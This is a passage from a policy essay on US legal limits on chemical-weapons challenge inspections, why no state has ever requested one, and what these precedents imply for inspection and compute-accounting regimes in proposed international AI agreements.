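The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot free the government from constitutional limits, so the argument was about what the Fourth Amendment requires. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a case about housing inspections, the Court allowed warrants without suspicion of a particular person if the inspections were reasonable. Hersey and Ventura thought this precedent did not fit challenge inspections, because the Court had assumed limited searches under a general plan. A challenge inspection targets one site because of an accusation, and can extend to records, computers and samples.

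Another line of cases lets officials inspect closely regulated businesses, such as liquor dealers and mines, without a warrant, since their owners know that inspectors will come. In the Federalist Society's article *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), a government arms-control lawyer using a pseudonym doubted that this exception covered even the chemical industry. The lawyer cited *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986) and asked how the government could treat all of industrial America as closely regulated. Hersey and Ventura, however, considered chemical companies heavily regulated already and objected mainly to searches of homes and other businesses.

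The exception looks plausible for a declared plant that files reports every year and expects routine visits, but it fits an undeclared warehouse badly. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court warned that inspections without a warrant might be unconstitutional if they were so "random, infrequent, or unpredictable" that the owner had no real expectation of them. After decades without a challenge inspection, it would be hard to claim that the warehouse's owner expected one.

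The Federalist Society article also raised the Appointments Clause, which governs how officers of the United States are appointed. The article argued that foreign inspectors who decide what to search, and then search it, exercise the power of federal officers although no American authority has appointed them. It conceded that a warrant from an American judge might answer the objection if the judge was free to refuse. The 1998 Act provides for such a judge when the owner refuses an inspection, and it forbids any inspection that the State Department has not authorized. The criminal warrant thus makes challenge inspections easier to defend in an American court but less likely to happen.

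Supporters of the Convention also pointed to its text, which requires "the greatest degree of access taking into account any constitutional obligations" about property and searches. The Federalist Society article names John Yoo, a legal scholar, among the experts who read this clause as allowing a warrant requirement. On that reading, the United States would not break the Convention merely by obeying a US judge who denied a warrant. Hersey and Ventura answered that using the clause to refuse an inspection, even legally, would be politically disastrous because it could destroy confidence in the inspections. If Iran kept inspectors out to protect a factory owner's rights, they argued, Americans would assume that it was covering up a violation.

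### The charge of treaty-breaking

The constitutional clause provides no comparable justification for section 307. The Convention lets a host protect national security only through managed access once an inspection is under way, and has no provision for refusing the inspection altogether. The Congressional Research Service's 2003 report *Chemical Weapons Convention* records that the Convention's supporters called section 307 and the sample ban "treaty-breaking". They argued that a presidential refusal could put the United States in violation, and that keeping samples in the country would weaken trust in the results.

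They also feared that other governments would copy the American exemptions. The Congressional Research Service described this fear but named no country that had done so. Even a government that hadn't copied them, though, could point to section 307 when it wanted to turn inspectors away.

Supporters of these provisions argued that they protected national security and trade secrets, and that the Senate would not have approved the Convention without safeguards. This argument is reasonable for the sample ban. The Convention lets a host limit which tests the inspectors run, but a company might still worry about what a foreign laboratory would do with a sample. The ban and the criminal warrant were also part of the bargain that won over senators such as Hagel.

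The case that section 307 made approval possible is much weaker, because it was not among the 28 conditions. The Senate passed the bill containing section 307 on 23 May 1997, a month after it approved the Convention. Supporters who disliked parts of the bill hoped to change them in negotiations between the two houses. Instead, the House put the Senate's text unchanged into a huge spending bill in October 1998. Section 307 cannot have won any votes for the treaty unless someone had privately promised in April that the president would have the power to refuse inspections. It can therefore be justified only as a protection for secret sites, and managed access already provides much of that protection.

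### Why no state has requested one

The disputes of 2026 described below went through other procedures, which suggests that the OPCW's count of zero challenge inspections is still correct. The OPCW could not have started one itself. Its director-general reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that its staff cannot initiate any investigation.

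The most favorable explanation is that the threat of inspection has deterred members from cheating, but Syria is strong evidence against it. The OPCW (2026) reported that its staff had spent more than 11 years trying to resolve gaps in Syria's declaration, which was neither accurate nor complete. In May 2026, AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical munitions. The Assad government had failed to declare everything despite the threat of a challenge inspection, and no one had requested one even though doubts about Syria were long-standing. The threat may have deterred other governments, but successful deterrence would leave little evidence.

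Weak evidence does not explain the Syrian case well either. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection instead of bombing Syria in April 2018. Governments confident enough to launch missiles presumably had enough information to request one. But they may have doubted that inspectors would find anything, since chemical weapons are easy to move. A search that found nothing would have helped Syria.

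Accusing another state has political consequences, but some governments have done it and still not asked for an inspection. In early 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden publicly blamed Russia for killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin in prison. Rampling repeated the charge for Britain in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* and called on Russia to answer the five states' questions. The five had asked them under the Convention's clarification procedure, which lets a member demand an explanation without sending inspectors. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that they filed the questions on 5 March, that Russia replied on 13 March and that France wrote again on 4 May. Russia's envoy denied that Russia was unwilling to cooperate, according to RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг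 утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026). A challenge inspection would have suited this case poorly, because inspectors search a place, and they might have found little in a prison two years after the poisoning.

Fear of retaliation is a plausible explanation but harder to test. A state that demands entry to a rival's laboratory may soon have to open its own. The president's veto gives the United States some protection, but using it just after demanding access elsewhere would look very bad. Russia's conduct fits this explanation, but also others. Sputnik's *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026) reported in November that Russia claimed to have found a system for producing toxic substances in Ukraine. Challenge inspections are meant for accusations of secret production, yet Russia instead asked OPCW experts to visit Russia and investigate Ukraine's alleged use of such substances.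 Russia may have feared a request in return, lacked evidence about particular sites or thought an inspection in wartime Ukraine impractical.

The best-documented explanation for why members don't use challenge inspections is that they prefer other procedures. The OPCW lists special missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain, and says that members requested them in response to modern threats. Such missions are less confrontational, but they work best when the host cooperates. The OPCW (2026) reports that it visited an undeclared location at a Syrian military base in January, after the two sides had postponed the trip in 2025 because of poor security. Syria's new authorities also supported the searches that turned up the munitions. Under Assad, years of talks had failed to produce a complete declaration. Gentler methods therefore explain what members do with a willing host,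 but not why they don't use challenge inspections against an unwilling one. In that case, it seems more likely that members doubt they would find anything and fear a request in return.

Practical problems would make a request even riskier. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies the inspectors could use. The OPCW also normally limits inspectors to seven years' service, which makes it harder to keep experienced staff, and none of its inspectors has ever carried out a challenge inspection.

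## How AI analysts use the chemical precedent

Several proposals for an international agreement on AI include challenge inspections, even though no state has ever requested one under the Convention. The proposals draw mainly on the Convention, with less attention to the American law that would determine what inspectors could do at a site in the United States.

### What the proposals borrow

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) looked for lessons for AI in five arms-control and export-control arrangements. They contrasted the OPCW with the treaty on biological weapons, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union belonged to that treaty while running a secret weapons program with more than 50,000 staff, which came to light only when scientists defected. Wasil and colleagues concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification. They credited the OPCW's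 success partly to its authority to conduct challenge inspections, although it has never conducted one. They also wrote that a member state cannot refuse such an inspection. That is true under the Convention, but section 307 of the 1998 Act lets the president refuse anyway. Their study covers neither the Act nor the Senate's conditions.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a system like the OPCW's for governing "compute", the computing power used to train and run AI. Chips would report their own activity, cloud companies would keep usage logs tied to verified customers, and inspectors would audit large data centers. Members could also request challenge inspections of sites they suspected of exceeding the limits. The paper credits the chemical system with making weapons programs hard to hide, which is too generous because Syria hid part of its program for years.

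Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite the 1998 Act as a precedent for restricting private industry to keep a treaty promise. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. The Act is a fair precedent for this, but the passage mentions only the duties it put on companies. It leaves out the companies' right to demand a warrant and the president's power to refuse an inspection.

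Their challenge inspections also differ from the Convention's, as do those in a closely related draft on the website If Anyone Builds It.

| | The Convention | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council's role | Three quarters can stop an inspection | A majority must approve it | All members must approve it |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after landing, at an undeclared site | 24 hours after the call for an inspection | 24 hours after the call for an inspection |
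| Choice of inspectors | Host can reject individuals in advance | Host and accuser both approve the team | Host and accuser both approve the team |

Inspectors would thus get in faster, but inspections would be harder to start. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council begins with only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites, which an accused state cannot do under the Convention. That power might persuade both to sign, but it would remove most of the deterrent between the two countries that matter most. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each run its own verification, including intelligence gathering.

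In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, researchers connected with Uppsala University, used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for two-party treaties. These percentages show how often negotiators chose such inspectors, not how well the inspections worked. The researchers propose a new AI organization modeled on the OPCW, especially in how it deals with industry.

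They also say that challenge inspections have gone unused because violators have powerful allies. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state would have to make an accusation. The host could still refuse the inspection, however.

### Counting chips instead of chemicals

The closest AI equivalent of the material balance is compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe. A data center records what its chips did, inspectors check the records, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. (A training run is the long computation that produces a model.)

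Suppose a data center runs 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, for 30 days. Its records account for all but 280,000 of the 7.2 million chip-hours, a gap of about 4 percent. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform that many. That is also about 280,000 chip-hours, so the gap is just big enough to hide a banned run. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would take up only 0.4 percent of the month's chip-hours. Large data centers therefore pose the same measurement problem as large chemical plants.

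Inspectors at a chemical plant can ask for batch records. The AI equivalent would be to rerun a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. Both sides would have to trust the computers used for the rerun, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Even perfect accounts of computing power would be an imperfect measure of what models can do. A ton of thiodiglycol still makes as much mustard gas as it did in 1997, but the same amount of training computation now produces a much more capable model than it did a few years ago. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at about a third of the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, partly to leave room for such progress. Even so, they expect that by the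 time an agreement takes effect, models trained at the limit will be more capable, perhaps much more, than models trained with that much computing power in 2025. A limit on training compute can therefore slow a developer down, but if it stays fixed, it will allow more dangerous models as methods improve.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so their draft limits compute as "an available proxy". It also restricts research into better algorithms. Inspectors could test finished models instead, but they would have to confirm that the tested model was the one in use, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests immature.

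Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that AI differs from chemical weapons because sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. But sarin is a poor comparison, because routine inspectors in the United States mostly visit plants that make ordinary chemicals. One difference is that AI inspectors might have to judge how dangerous a new product is, which these chemical inspectors do not have to do.

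### Secrets, staff and incentives

American chemical companies protected their secrets by covering pipes and moving barrels that inspectors did not need to see. An AI company could protect its secrets in a similar way if inspectors only wanted to count chips and install cameras, which Scher and Thiergart think could start immediately, given access. Protecting secrets is harder when inspectors want to know what the chips did. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could interview AI developers' staff, audit their training records and possibly review their code. Training records and code are among the things a company most wants to hide.

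A leak could also do more damage in AI, because a rival that copies a trained model can run it on its own chips, while one that learns a chemical process still has to build a plant.

Two technical reports from 2025 cover possible ways around this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification, including security features inside chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Some of the devices would analyze sensitive data without revealing it to inspectors, but engineers have yet to build or properly test many of them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that states could not yet verify rules for data center computations, but could after five years of serious effort. Chemical inspectors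 did not face this delay because their basic tools were sampling kits and company records.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a smaller role for human inspectors, who would visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. They would have little reason to see any code, but the monitoring equipment would have to exist first.

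The small number of leading AI companies would make inspection easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies together have around 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors might visit an American plant making unscheduled chemicals once in 25 years, whereas an AI inspectorate could visit every leading laboratory several times a year. The number of sites would depend on what the treaty covers. The draft covers any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. A treaty limited to giant data centers would be much easier to police, but Harack and colleagues warn that developers may learn to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

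Hiring inspectors for an AI agency would be hard. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the OPCW and its nuclear counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that copied the OPCW's seven-year limit on service would also keep losing inspectors it had trained. Their training would go out of date too, because AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change some limits immediately for up to 30 days, which the American senators who worried about the OPCW's powers in 1997 would probably have disliked.

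The chemical and AI cases differ most in the companies' incentives. The Convention banned weapons that chemical companies did not sell, and it threatened their exports of other chemicals if the United States stayed out. The draft AI agreement also uses trade as an incentive, because members could normally buy AI chips from one another while the agreement controlled sales to everyone else. But it would stop the leading AI companies from training the larger models on which they compete. Joining would harm their business far more than it harmed the chemical companies, and the export rules might not make up for that.

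A milder agreement could offer a better bargain. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries. If verification could show how foreign buyers used the chips, the government might permit more sales. Chip makers would then have a reason to support inspections, as chemical exporters did, though AI developers might not.

### The 1998 Act in a data center

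Suppose the United States has joined a treaty that limits training runs, and Congress has copied the 1998 Act with chips in place of chemicals. Inspectors then select a declared data center in Arizona for a routine visit, and its owner refuses consent.

If a data center's operator refused an inspection, the refusal would probably cause only a short delay. An administrative warrant depends mainly on whether the inspectors followed the proper procedure, which a judge could check without knowing anything about AI. Data centers often run other companies' work, so Congress would have to decide whether those customers could also refuse. Otherwise the consent and warrant rules would work much as they do for a chemical plant.

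Inside the site, the inspectors could count chips, compare serial numbers with the declaration and read the power meters. They would then ask for the training logs, and the owner would point out that the Act puts research data off limits. Chemical plants usually keep production and research records separately, but an AI company's log of a large training run is arguably both. If the exclusion applied, the inspectors could not complete the main purpose of their visit, which was to find out what the chips had been used for.

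The exclusion has an exception for records that the treaty requires inspectors to see. Inspections under an AI treaty would therefore remain useful if the treaty explicitly named training logs. Providing only for "necessary access" would lead to disputes at every site. Negotiators could fix this problem, but only before the Senate voted.

The ban on sending samples abroad would do less harm. The equivalent of a sample might be a copy of a model or part of a log, and inspectors could examine either in the United States. The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter than the Act on this point, since it forbids inspectors to take any data or storage devices from a training site. Other countries would still need to trust the computers that did the analysis. One proposal from Harack and colleagues is a data center that all sides have verified, and under the ban the United States would need one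 at home.

If an AI law copied section 307, a president could cancel an entire inspection on national security grounds. Those grounds would be hard to justify for a plant that makes acetone but easy to justify for a leading AI laboratory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's models as increasingly central to American national security, and a company that does military or intelligence work would have an obvious reason to ask the president for help. The laboratories that other countries most wanted to inspect would therefore have the best case for an exemption.

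Baker and colleagues mention that a possible remedy is to treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. This would make the consequences of refusal more serious, but it would not give inspectors access.

Requiring a criminal warrant for challenge inspections might cause less trouble for AI than it does for chemicals. A foreign accusation about nerve agent is likely to depend on a secret source. But thousands of undeclared chips leave sales records and use a lot of electricity, and American investigators could obtain evidence of both themselves. If Congress made it a crime to keep a large cluster undeclared, that evidence might amount to probable cause. It would be much harder to show a judge that a declared data center had secretly done a forbidden run.

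### Two readings of the record

The hopeful reading is that the United States has already shown it will accept foreign inspectors in private plants. They have been entering American chemical plants since 2000, under a treaty that a Republican Senate approved and rules that Congress wrote. Companies complained about some of the details and then adapted. On this reading, the warrant procedure is also good enough to reuse for AI.

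On a skeptical reading, the United States agreed to inspections that placed little burden on it. The visits are short, companies have spent an average of about $12,000 on each, and most of the plants make products of no military interest. The president kept the right to refuse an inspection and has had little reason to use it. The country's record of compliance under those conditions is poor evidence of what it would do if inspectors wanted to enter a laboratory that the government considered vital.

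The history of biological weapons supports the skeptics. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. The United States rejected the proposed inspection system in 2001, four years after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues report two reasons: the risk to confidential information and the argument that cheaters could still hide their work at undeclared sites. AI companies resemble drug companies more than bulk chemical makers, because so much of their value lies in knowledge that an inspector might carry away.

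But the United States has also accepted inspectors when the stakes were high. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah run by the company Hercules and watched what left it, while 30 Americans did the same at a Soviet missile factory. In return, the United States got equivalent access to its rival's factory, which a president could not expect to keep after turning the Soviets away. This is a better precedent for an agreement with China than the chemical inspections, though watching what leaves a factory is far less intrusive than reading a company's training logs.

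### Where Washington and the companies stand

The current administration has shown little interest in any international body for AI. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, the United States opposed all multilateral efforts to govern AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 it voted against a UN scientific panel whose only job was to assess AI's effects, losing 117 to 2 with only Paraguay on its side. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace: "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate."

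Some of these objections were specifically to the UN. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records the American complaint that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, and Lovelace said the administration would support cooperation among "like-minded nations". The OPCW is a separate organization with its own treaty, so a similar body for AI would avoid the complaint about mandates. But a group of like-minded nations would probably not include China, and inspections among allies would do little to reassure anyone about Chinese laboratories.

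The United States has been more willing to talk to China directly. On 21 July 2026, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *US and China reportedly set to have AI talks in September* that the two governments planned to discuss the risks of their most powerful models. Such talks fall far short of an agreement to admit inspectors. On 21 September, Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that Germany, Canada and other countries had called for a global body to oversee AI and that the United States had not joined them.

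Some AI companies have gone further than the government. By 18 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic was urging its rivals to pursue a form of arms control for AI, and Hallas noted that the twenty countries' call resembled a proposal from the company. In mid-September the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discussed new commitments by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies in connection with a proposed slowdown. Supporting a slowdown or an oversight body does not yet mean accepting foreign inspectors. The chemical industry, by contrast, had helped negotiators work out inspection rules for years before its executives lobbied the Senate.

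In 1997 the Clinton administration wanted the Convention and had to win over the Senate, whereas for AI the current administration would first have to change its own mind. It might then also need the votes of 67 senators, because condition 25 commits the Senate to considering militarily significant arms limits only as treaties.
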